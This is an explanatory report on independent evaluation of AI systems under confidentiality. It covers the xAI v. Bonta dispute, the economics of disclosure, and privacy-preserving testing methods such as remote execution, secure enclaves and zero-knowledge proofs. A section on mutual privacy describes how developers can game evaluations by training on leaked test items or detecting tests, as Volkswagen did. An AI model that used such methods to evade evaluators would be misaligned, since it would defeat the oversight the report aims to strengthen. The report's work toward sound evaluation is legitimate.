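The main American test case for AI is *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns a California law known as AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data sets, their approximate size, and any licences, personal information or cleaning. Developers do not have to publish the data or the model's weights. A system that only marks nodules on X-rays is not generative, so AB 2013 would not apply to it, but the case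 could influence later laws that do.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It made three arguments. The law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague for a company to know how much detail to give.

The claim about trade secrets has two versions. The bolder one is that California has taken the property outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a case involving trade secrets on that theory. Under the more conventional version, a court would weigh the economic damage to the company, the purpose of the law and the company's reasonable expectations.

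Hattingh doubts that a general summary would do much damage. A company could reveal that it filters its data, for example, without revealing a new filtering method. He argues that the summaries could serve the law's purpose by helping people spot biases, outdated information or test questions that had leaked into the training data, but he acknowledges that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of these needs.

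xAI is on firmer ground about expectations. The law dates from September 2024 but covers models released since January 2022, and xAI released its first model in November 2023. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes, developers of older models had no notice of the duty when they invested. Under the reasoning in Monsanto, that helps xAI. California can reply that nobody had promised to keep such summaries secret, which was also true of Monsanto's oldest data.

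Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives his reasons:

- **Trade secrets:** Data sets could qualify in principle, but xAI had described the industry in general terms. It had not alleged that its own data sets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.
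- **Free speech:** The summaries probably counted as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.
- **Vagueness:** The challenge was premature, and xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

The judge did not rule that the law was constitutional, and xAI can still try to prove that particular facts are trade secrets. It will have to be specific, as PTC had to be in Europe. A court can examine the details under seal, so a company need not make a secret public to defend it. Other companies' behaviour also weakens xAI's case. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. But those summaries are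 very general, so they don't show that a more detailed one would be harmless.

xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which is a fair question about a list of topics that the law leaves open-ended. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to post their summaries. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

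Whatever the court decides, an evaluator of a sector AI system will learn little from such a summary. It might show that a developer licensed medical images from hospitals, but not whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets. California chose to give everyone a little information, but an evaluator usually needs much more and can accept conditions that could not be imposed on the whole public.

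Sokhansanj points to another approach in SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. This makes a takings claim less likely to succeed, but it also gives developers a way to withhold embarrassing results. A regulator could discourage this by checking the unredacted version.

### What economists have measured

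Economic studies support part of the commercial objection, the claim that protection encourages investment. In *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (2022), Fabian Gaessler and Stefan Wagner studied drugs that lost a patent during development, which left data exclusivity as their only protection. Companies were less likely to bring a drug to market when they expected a shorter period without competition. But the study measures the effect of losing protection from competing products, which harms a company much more than letting an evaluator inspect some files.

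The 2007 US law on trial registration offers a more direct test of the effects of disclosure, because it required private companies to reveal information about their trials that they could previously have kept secret. Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor (2022) used project-by-project records of drug development to compare companies' behaviour before and after the law. Private companies affected by the law became significantly more likely to sell shares to the public. A company that lists on a stock exchange has to disclose a great deal, so secrecy is one reason to stay private. The law had already removed some of that secrecy, so these companies had less to lose by going public.

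This shows that companies value secrecy enough to change how they raise money, but not that they ran fewer trials. Easier access to investors may even have helped some companies.

Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examined how drug companies respond when a competitor's project fails. Krieger compared companies' projects before and after such a failure with similar projects unaffected by one. When the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology, companies abandoned their own projects at more than twice the previous rate. They seem to have treated the failure mainly as a warning about the science, since the loss of a competitor alone should have made them keener to continue.

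Society probably benefits when companies learn from a rival's failure, since they can stop spending money on a drug that is unlikely to work and fewer patients join trials of it. The company that failed gets nothing in return, while its rivals save money by using what it paid to learn. AI developers have the same reason to keep quiet about an approach that didn't work. The study can't show whether every abandoned project deserved to end, and some of the drugs may have succeeded if companies had continued.

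Secrecy also hinders other companies and researchers. Heidi Williams (2013) studied Celera, a company that raced a public project to sequence the human genome. Celera charged for commercial use of its data and restricted redistribution for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same genes. Williams compared those genes with others that had always been public, and estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The effect persisted after the restrictions ended. Celera's genes may have differed from the others in ways that also affected research, though Williams found similar results with several methods.

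These studies all concern information that reached the public or competitors, or restrictions on who could use it. None measured what it costs a developer to show data to an evaluator who must keep the data confidential. That cost should be lower, though the developer still has to prepare the files and accept some risk of a leak.

### Putting a price on a leak

Suppose a leak of the X-ray developer's training data would cost the developer $20 million, and an evaluation has a 1% chance of causing one. The expected loss is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. The developer and evaluator can compare that figure with the cost of making a leak less likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

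| | Evaluator receives a copy | Evaluator works at the developer's offices | Same, with a second security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $70,000 | $160,000 |

Having evaluators work at the developer's offices is well worth the money. The second security team costs another $100,000 but reduces the expected loss by only $10,000, so a developer that insists on it is probably too cautious or hoping to make the evaluation unaffordable.

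The calculation should also include the harm that an evaluation prevents. If the evaluation has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $5 million of harm to patients and hospitals, its expected benefit is $500,000. Subtracting $150,000 for the evaluator's work and $70,000 for safeguards and the remaining risk leaves society with an expected gain of $280,000. Even if the evaluator simply received a copy, the evaluation would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak stayed below 1.75%.

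The chance of a leak is the least reliable number, because evaluations of this kind are too rare to provide a good record. Evaluators should therefore try several values. If the decision is the same at 0.1% and at 1%, they don't need to determine which is right.

Even if an evaluation is beneficial overall, the developer may bear the risk of a leak while patients receive the benefit. A small company might not survive a $20 million loss, even if such a loss is unlikely. The evaluator could carry insurance that pays the developer after a leak, or a regulator could cover the cost of safeguards. Secrecy agreements also help, but a university department that broke one probably couldn't pay $20 million in damages.

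The cheapest safeguard is often for evaluators to request less information. If a leaked table of case-by-case results would cost the developer $500,000 and the chance of a leak is 1%, the expected loss is $5,000, and elaborate security would cost more than that.

### Whether exclusivity suits training data

Drug data stay useful for as long as companies sell the drug, because the molecule doesn't change. Training data usually lose value as hospitals replace their scanners, new treatments change how patients look on an X-ray, and competitors build their own collections. If the X-ray developer's images lost 30% of their value each year, a collection worth $20 million today would be worth about $6.9 million after three years, $3.4 million after five and less than $600,000 after ten. For most of a ten-year protection period, few competitors would want the images.

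How quickly data loses its value will vary between sectors and between files. A bank's fraud records may go out of date in months because criminals change their methods, while X-rays of a rare disease could remain valuable for decades. Any fixed period of protection would be too long for some data and too short for others.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. A generic manufacturer has to tell the regulator that it is relying on someone else's trials, and the regulator can refuse the application. A company that trains a model on a rival's leaked images doesn't have to tell anyone, and the finished product may show no obvious trace of them. A legal ban on using the images would protect the developer only if somebody could detect a breach, so for training data, preventing copies is much more useful than granting a period of exclusive use.

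Exclusivity is better suited to the test evidence that a developer submits for approval, since the regulator can see when a competitor relies on it. Two or three years would probably be enough for software that changes often. After that, competitors could pay the developer to use any evidence that still has value. The exclusive period should start when the product first goes on sale and should not restart with each update, or a developer could extend its protection indefinitely by releasing new versions.

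Lawmakers could also delay publication of commercially sensitive facts, such as the names of the 40 hospitals, for a similar period, as long as evaluators who work in confidence receive those facts at once.

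## Running tests on data the evaluator never holds

Evaluators can answer many questions about a developer's data without receiving a copy. They either inspect the data where it is stored or send a program that returns only the answer. Both approaches make a leak less likely, but the evaluator has to trust whoever controls the files and the computer.

| Arrangement | Where the test runs | Whom or what the evaluator must trust | Tried on a commercial system? |
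|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading room | Developer's offices | The developer, to show the real files | Yes, at OpenAI in 2026 |
| Secure analysis environment | An independent operator's computers | The operator, and the developer who supplied the files | Mostly drug-trial data so far |
| Remote execution | Developer's computers | The developer, to run the approved program on the real data | Yes, at LinkedIn and Dailymotion |
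| Federated testing | Each hospital's computers | The hospitals, to label cases and report scores correctly | Mainly research models |
| Protected hardware | A sealed part of a rented computer | The chip maker and the cloud company | Yes, on a Google language model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer's computers | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Only openly available models |

### Visiting the data

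In a supervised reading room, the developer puts files on a computer with no internet connection, and the evaluator studies them there and leaves with notes. The three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI and the experts who review hurricane models for Florida worked roughly this way. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favors on-site evaluation over any remote method because the developer keeps full control over its weights and training data. It also warns that governments may regard foreign evaluators as spies. For hospital software, travel and staff time are probably bigger obstacles.

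Even in a reading room, the developer relies on the evaluator's discretion, because the evaluator can easily remember the names of 40 hospitals, though not a million X-rays. Reading rooms are best for licences, labelling instructions and small samples of images. They are poorly suited to comparing a million files unless the evaluator can also run software.

A secure analysis environment, like those of the drug-trial platforms, lets evaluators run tests on data they never hold. An independent operator holds the data and checks each result before releasing it. However, the X-ray developer would have to give the operator its images, which its licences may forbid.

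### Sending a program to the data

With remote execution, the data stay on the developer's computers and the evaluator never sees them. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, makes free software for this called PySyft. A typical test has five steps:

1. The developer provides mock data, which are invented records in the same format as the real ones.
2. The evaluator writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
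3. The developer reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The developer's computers run the program on the real data.
5. The developer checks the result and sends it to the evaluator.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a research group that hosted more than 200,000 documents for training a language model. Over several months, the two organisations built and ran a program that searched these documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The program flagged about 60 documents.

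The search for *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The search for RSV, a respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it flagged were relevant. EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator who cannot see the data would not know which relevant documents the program had missed, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a method's accuracy before using it remotely.

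Researchers have also used remote execution on commercial systems. OpenDP, a privacy software project, reports that LinkedIn let outside researchers query about 70 million rows from the system that ranks posts in users' feeds, with each row recording the top post in one session. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, four researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The X-ray developer's million images would fill a much smaller table at one row per image, but processing the images themselves would take far more computing.

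The fourth and fifth steps are the weak points. A developer could run the program on a cleaned-up copy of the data, or withhold an embarrassing result. If the evaluator has registered the test and the date its results are due, outsiders will at least notice a missing result. Showing that the program ran on the right data takes separate checks.

### What the results can give away

A program with no limits on its output can return the confidential data itself. Developers can prevent this by limiting the size of the output. If the evaluator may receive only 20 counts of up to six digits each, the result holds about 50 bytes, while a single chest X-ray can take up several million bytes.

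A few counts can be enough to reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose an evaluator asks how many patients over 80 at one hospital had a nodule, and the answer is 12. The evaluator then asks the same question but excludes a patient born on a particular day, and the answer is 11. The evaluator now knows that the excluded patient had a nodule.

One defence is to withhold small counts, but this would not stop the comparison of 12 with 11. Differential privacy protects against that comparison by adding random noise to each answer. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

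The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that used both defences, adding noise with ε = 1 to each combined count and hiding any result below 5. The pilot tested data sharing, not an AI system, but the same settings show what noise would do to the X-ray system's results.

For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which keeps the noise within 3/ε of zero about 95% of the time. The table applies this to the number of nodules the system found on portable scanners, assuming the total number of nodules is already public.

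| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| True result | 60 of 80 (75%) | 6,000 of 8,000 (75%) |
| Likely range with ε = 1 | 57 to 63 (71% to 79%) | 5,997 to 6,003 (75%) |
| Likely range with ε = 0.1 | 30 to 90 (38% to over 100%) | 5,970 to 6,030 (74.6% to 75.4%) |

With ε = 1, the noise is tolerable even in the small test. A sample of 80 nodules already has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points, and the noise adds less than that. With ε = 0.1, the small test's result is useless. Noise therefore distorts results most for small groups, such as people with a rare disease or patients scanned on an unusual machine, which an evaluator may most want to check for faults.

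An evaluator who could ask the same question 100 times could average the answers and remove most of the noise. To prevent this, the developer sets a privacy budget, which limits the total ε across all the evaluator's questions. With a budget of 1, the evaluator could ask one question at ε = 1 or ten at ε = 0.1. LinkedIn's data managers set such budgets. An evaluator should therefore decide which questions matter most before starting, as registration already requires.

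Differential privacy protects individuals but does little to protect trade secrets. The noise it adds to hide one patient's data would not hide the fact that 70% of the training images came from one manufacturer's scanners. If that fact is commercially sensitive, the developer has to refuse to answer the question or get the evaluator to keep the answer confidential.

### Finding test images in the training data

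Remote execution works well for checking whether the X-ray developer tested its system on images it had also used for training, because the evaluator needs to see only a few totals.

Suppose the training set has a million images and the test set has 5,000, of which 500 show a nodule. The evaluator's program computes a fingerprint of every file and looks for fingerprints that occur in both sets. Once it has read the files, an ordinary computer can compare the two lists of fingerprints in seconds.

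Exact fingerprints match only if the files are identical. If the developer shrank an image before training but kept the original in the test set, the two files have completely different fingerprints. Saving the image in another format or making it slightly brighter has the same effect.

The program can find altered copies with a perceptual fingerprint, which depends on what the image looks like. A simple version shrinks each image to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its left, giving 64 yes-or-no values. The table shows five neighbouring pixels from an original and its resized copy.

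| | Brightness | Brighter than the pixel before? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, 60, 58, 71, 90 | Yes, no, yes, yes |
| Resized copy | 53, 59, 58, 72, 89 | Yes, no, yes, yes |

Only one brightness value is unchanged, but the answers are the same. In practice a few of the 64 answers may differ, so the program treats two images as a possible match if, say, five or fewer differ.

Chest X-rays are especially hard to tell apart because they all look alike at this size, with two dark lungs and a pale heart. Comparing 5,000 test images with a million training images means checking five billion pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a million looked like a match, the program would still report 5,000 false matches. It therefore has to compare each possible match again at higher resolution, and a person can then inspect a sample of the remaining pairs in a reading room. Simple perceptual fingerprints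 also miss cropped or rotated images. To find those, the program can use a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images.

The evaluator should measure how well the program works before sending it. They could resize, crop and brighten 200 public X-rays and count how many of the altered copies the program recognises. If it recognises 190, it will probably miss about one in 20 of the developer's altered copies, provided the developer altered its images in similar ways.

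Suppose the program finds that 100 of the 500 test images with nodules have a copy in the training data. The system flagged 98 of those 100, but only 352 of the other 400. Its sensitivity on images it had not learned from is therefore 88%, compared with the 90% in the brochure. With 400 images the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the brochure's figure could still be correct, but the developer's test is weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

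To find different X-rays of the same patient, the program has to compare patient identifiers, which ordinary fingerprints do not protect well. A ten-digit patient number has only ten billion possible values, so anyone with a list of fingerprints can compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for matches. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each fingerprint. If the evaluator's own patient list is also confidential, the two sides can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals which entries the lists share and nothing about the others.

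### Why the evaluator needs secrecy too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most proposals for outside evaluation protect only the developer's privacy. A developer who sees the evaluator's test questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores on that test will then mean very little.

Suppose the X-ray system finds 85% of nodules in new patients. A hospital sends 140 X-rays with nodules to the developer's server, and 100 of them end up in the training data for the next version. If that version finds all 100 and 85% of the other 40, it will score 134 out of 140, or 96%, even though it still finds only 85% of nodules in new patients.

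There is good evidence that such leaks happen with language models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Much of that leakage probably came from material published on the internet, so the danger is smaller for private hospital images.

A developer who knows how a test works may be able to cheat on it without seeing the test cases. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that used steering wheel position, speed and other readings to detect an official emissions test, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. Similarly, a developer who knows that an evaluator will measure only sensitivity can score well by lowering the alarm threshold.

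Some companies offer not to store what customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be unable to verify this. Remote execution does not keep the evaluator's tests private either, because the developer reads the evaluator's program before approving it. This is a serious problem when the program contains secret test cases. It hardly matters when the program searches for duplicates, since knowing the search method does not remove them.

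It may help to let the developer see more, since outsiders may want to check the evaluator's work and the developer may know how to improve the test. After reading an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote Anthropic on this, reply that an accreditation body could check evaluators' competence and that developers could help by giving evaluators more information about the model.

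For the X-ray system, a hospital could discuss the file format and method with the developer in advance but keep the images and diagnoses secret. After the test, the developer should have a chance to dispute diagnoses it thinks are wrong. The hospital could show it some of the images in which the system missed nodules, then replace those images before the next test.

### Sending the software to many hospitals

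Federated testing gives some protection to both the developer and the hospitals that own the test data. The developer sends its software to each hospital, which runs it on its own patients' data and returns only the scores. MLCommons, a consortium that creates AI benchmarks, runs a platform for this called MedPerf. A committee first agrees on the task, data format and measures. Each hospital then prepares its cases, runs the packaged model and approves its results before sending them. In a 2022 competition for models that outline brain tumours on scans, the organisers used MedPerf to test 41 research models at 32 sites on six continents.

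The hospitals should report counts as well as percentages. If the system finds 9 of 10 nodules at one hospital and 60 of 100 at another, the average of the two percentages is 75%, but the system found 69 of 110 nodules overall, or 63%. Counts from a very small hospital can reveal something about individual patients, so the organisers may need to combine counts from several hospitals or add noise to them.

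The main costs are labelling cases and converting each hospital's records to the common format. A central team can't look at the images to find out why one hospital's result is odd, so it depends on local staff.

The developer takes a risk because each hospital receives a copy of the software. Encryption protects the copy in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the model to run it. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has therefore also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models on protected hardware.

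### Protected hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The developer can load its model and the evaluator can load its test cases without either seeing what the other loaded.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind to use a proprietary language model and another organisation's secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is a smaller commercial model and ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). Neither institute could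 see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

Trask and colleagues describe the process:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the computer off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip produces a signed list of fingerprints of the software it is running. Each side compares the list with fingerprints of the published source code, and goes no further unless they match.
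3. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or test so that each can write compatible programs.
4. Each side uploads its confidential files in encrypted form. The enclave runs a program only after both have approved it.
5. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

The fourth step is difficult because the programs may contain trade secrets, and neither side wants to approve code it can't read. To solve this, each side can black out parts of its program, and the enclave restricts the hidden parts to an approved list of functions. Those functions do basic calculations and can't send anything out of the enclave.

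The signatures depend on secret keys inside the chip, so both sides have to trust its manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended on Google more than they would have with an independent cloud company. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from current Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. A hospital with very sensitive data could reduce these risks by choosing a cloud company with no stake in the result.

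The cost depends heavily on the type of chip. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave worked only with an ordinary processor (CPU), so they had to compress the model. The table compares this setup with a similar CPU without an enclave and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. A token is a word or part of a word.

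| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it used a CPU. The enclave itself slowed the model by about 10% and, because it needed a larger machine, roughly doubled the cost. The drop in accuracy also matters, because an evaluator who tests a compressed model is testing a slightly different product.

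Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which avoids most of these problems. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 publication about the hardware, not from timing their pilot. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered it unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Later that year, other researchers ran models with up to 70 billion, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), though models of that size needed GPU enclaves. X-ray models usually have far fewer parameters, so their size should not be an obstacle.

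An enclave does not limit what the approved results reveal. If the evaluator's program returns the model's answer to every question, the evaluator could use those answers to train an imitation of the model. The developer still has to insist that the program return only overall scores or a limited number of answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data that went into it. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker. For example, the developer could keep the X-ray system's locked weights secret and still prove that they produced a given answer.

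The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights, so that any later change would show. It then runs the model and produces a proof along with the answer. Most of a neural network's work is adding up long lists of products, and the evaluator's computer can check such a sum without repeating it. In one common method, checking a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the evaluator's software picks a random number, the developer's software has to give a consistent reply, and the number of terms left to check halves. A false total has almost no chance of passing every round.

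Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one can take a long time.

| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 15 million parameters | One image | 88.3 seconds |
| Language model, 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Just under 15 minutes |
| Language model, 13 billion | Main operations for 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Language model, 31 billion | Generated text | About 0.02 seconds per token |

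The first figure, from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), describes an older system, but the model is the closest of the four to the X-ray system. At that speed, proving the answers for 700 X-rays would take about 17 hours on one machine, and detailed X-rays would take longer. That is slow but practical for a test a hospital runs once per version.

The second and fourth figures are from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The fourth is a company's own figure for its prover on a single H100. The table suggests that proofs are becoming practical even for large models, but it doesn't measure progress exactly because the systems used different hardware and security settings. Memory can be a limit as well as time. When Xia and colleagues tried to prove one step of further training for a 13-billion-parameter model, the job was too big for a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but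 finished in under six minutes on one with 80.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the source of the third figure, uses proofs to stop a developer from preparing for the test. The evaluator chooses a measure, such as the gap in performance between two groups of people, then the developer commits to its model's weights, and then the evaluator reveals the questions. The developer can't adjust the committed model, but it does see the questions, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next version. An enclave would keep the questions secret.

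Proofs can also cover training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An evaluator can then ask questions about the hidden data and get a proof with each answer. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), ZkAudit works with MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and with a recommendation model, and can check hidden training data for copyrighted material.

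A similar check could look for the X-ray developer's test images in its training data. If the developer left the duplicates out of the committed training data, it could not prove that the remaining images had produced its weights. But proving a whole training run takes far more work than proving one answer, so for now a developer with a million images would find it much easier to let the evaluator's program search them.

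## Checking that the data shown are the data used

An evaluator can run a sound test and still reach a wrong conclusion if the developer supplies the wrong files. The X-ray developer might give the evaluator a tidied copy of its dataset, install version 3.3 instead of the expected 3.2, or lose one hospital's records while moving to a new server. Many such mismatches are probably honest mistakes, but they mislead a hospital just as much as deliberate ones, and mostly the same checks find both.

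### How inspectors check a drug trial

In a drug trial, hospital staff record what happens to each patient, and the sponsor's dataset should match those original records. The regulator's inspectors visit the hospital and compare the two. The FDA usually announces routine inspections in advance and visits only a few of a trial's sites, which it chooses by risk.

Statistical checks can help choose which sites to inspect, and the EMA's pilot used patient-level data partly for this purpose. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs that look for visits dated on weekends or holidays, too many rounded numbers, final digits that appear too often, and measurements that vary too little. They tried the programs on three trials, one of which contained errors and fake patients created for the test. A strange pattern is a reason to visit a site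 but doesn't prove fraud. If too many blood pressures end in 0 or 5, someone may have invented them, or a busy nurse may have rounded the readings from a dial.

Some patterns in data are harder to explain innocently. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* (Terré, Becker and colleagues, 2025) quotes a European assessment of a children's influenza vaccine. In the whole trial, 1,114 of 4,702 children had an influenza-like illness, but at one site none of the 152 vaccinated children did. If every child had the same 23.6% risk, independently of the others, the probability of no cases among those 152 would be (1 − 0.236)¹⁵², or about two in a billion billion. Influenza spreads from child to child, so a site with no cases is less improbable than the formula implies, but the result is still far too suspicious to ignore.

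### An approval that inspections reversed

In November 2008, the EMA's medicines committee recommended approval of Zeftera, an antibiotic for complicated skin infections. Two trials with 1,612 patients had found that it worked about as well as existing antibiotics. The company, Janssen-Cilag, then told the committee that FDA inspectors had found some of the trial data unreliable.

According to EMA's *Refusal Assessment Report for Zeftera*, the committee then asked the European Commission to send its recommendation back and ordered its own inspections, while outside auditors checked 42 sites for the company. The company then reanalysed the trials without 11 sites, seven faulted by inspectors and four by the auditors. The results were similar, and they were also broadly similar among the 476 patients at nine sites that inspectors had visited and judged acceptable.

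The committee nevertheless recommended refusal in February 2010 and, according to EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Zeftera* (2010), confirmed it that June. Each round of checks had found more bad sites, so the committee no longer trusted the sites nobody had visited. It also pointed out that careless trials make two treatments look more alike. Suppose an old drug cures 90% of patients and a new one 75%. If staff guess a third of the outcomes in each group, and guess "cured" equally often in both, the recorded difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.

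Careless records can help an AI developer in the same way if it claims that its system works equally well for men and women, or that an update made nothing worse.

### How often inspectors find serious problems

*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) covers 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023. The FDA found nothing that required action in 81.2% of them. In 18.5% it found problems but left the site to correct them voluntarily, and in nine inspections (0.3%) it decided on official action. Inspectors had recommended official action in 26 cases, but the agency's reviewers agreed in eight and added one of their own. The analysis, written by FDA staff, excludes inspections prompted by complaints, which account for most of the serious findings.

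The rate is much higher among medicines that failed to gain approval. Terré and colleagues examined 285 European applications that regulators had refused or companies had withdrawn. The public reports on 57 of them mentioned an inspection, and in 28 of those the findings cast doubt on the data. The share among all inspected trials must be lower, because the EMA usually describes an inspection when it influenced the decision. Neither study shows how many trials have unreliable data, because inspectors don't choose sites at random.

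Doctors rarely hear about these findings. Only one of the 61 publications on the inspected European trials mentioned them, and Terré and colleagues found no later corrections or retractions that mentioned them.

### Five checks for an AI system

An evaluator of an AI system can borrow the comparison with original records and add checks that are possible only with digital files.

| Check | What it can show | Main assumption | Use at commercial scale |
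|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody changed the files after a certain date | The files were right on that date | File fingerprints are routine in software |
| Origin log | Where the data came from and how the developer used them | The developer made truthful entries | Signed logs are common for software, less so for training data |
| Tracing random records | Few of the listed records differ from the originals | The hospitals still have the originals and will cooperate | Routine in drug trials, with little published experience in AI |
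| Version check | The version in use is the one the evaluator tested | The server does not treat test cases specially | Easy for installed software, harder for online services |
| Proof of training data | The listed data produced the model | The developer can't defeat the recording software | Research only, on models of up to 2 billion parameters |

### Fixing the files in advance

Before the evaluator chooses which records to examine, the X-ray developer computes a fingerprint of each of its million images together with the image's label. As with patient identifiers, it includes a secret random number in each calculation to prevent guessing. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one short code remains. It publishes this code and another for the model's weights.

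The evaluator can later ask for image number 614,205. The developer supplies the image, its label and secret number, and about 20 of the intermediate codes. The evaluator can use these to recalculate the published code. If the result differs, the developer has changed something.

The computation doesn't take long. At ten million bytes per image and a gigabyte per second, fingerprinting the whole collection takes just under three hours. The commitments that zero-knowledge proofs need require more computation, but Xia and colleagues cite times of under ten minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

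The date of the commitment matters because a developer who commits the day before an evaluation could already have altered the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore has the developer commit to its data before training, since a fingerprint of the finished model doesn't show how the developer made it.

An origin log records where the data came from and how the developer used them to build the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes recording the versions of each dataset, how the developer sampled from them, the training code and settings, the software and hardware, and the fingerprint of the resulting model. The developer signs these entries and ties them to one model file, so it can't present the same log for another model. The X-ray developer could also record each image's hospital, licence and date of arrival. A signature shows who made an entry and that nobody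 has altered it since, but the entry may have been false when it was made.

Someone outside the company should keep a copy of the log. FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), a warning letter to an American drug company, says that a contractor deleted electronic results and their change history for all 47 patients in a trial, two days after the agency announced an inspection of one trial site. The company said that the contractor had not consulted it and that it had recovered all but 11 of the tests from a backup. The FDA replied that it could not verify the results without the original electronic data and their history. According to Pink Sheet's *Deleted Clinical Trial Data Derailed Applied Therapeutics’ Govorestat NDA*, the company's handling of the deletion and of dosing errors contributed to the agency's refusal to approve the drug.

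### Tracing random records to their source

Once the developer has committed to a numbered list of images, the evaluator picks numbers at random and asks the hospitals for the original X-rays and reports. A reviewer then compares each image, diagnosis and date with the developer's copy. The hospitals need a way to match anonymised images to their own files, and the licence should provide for this.

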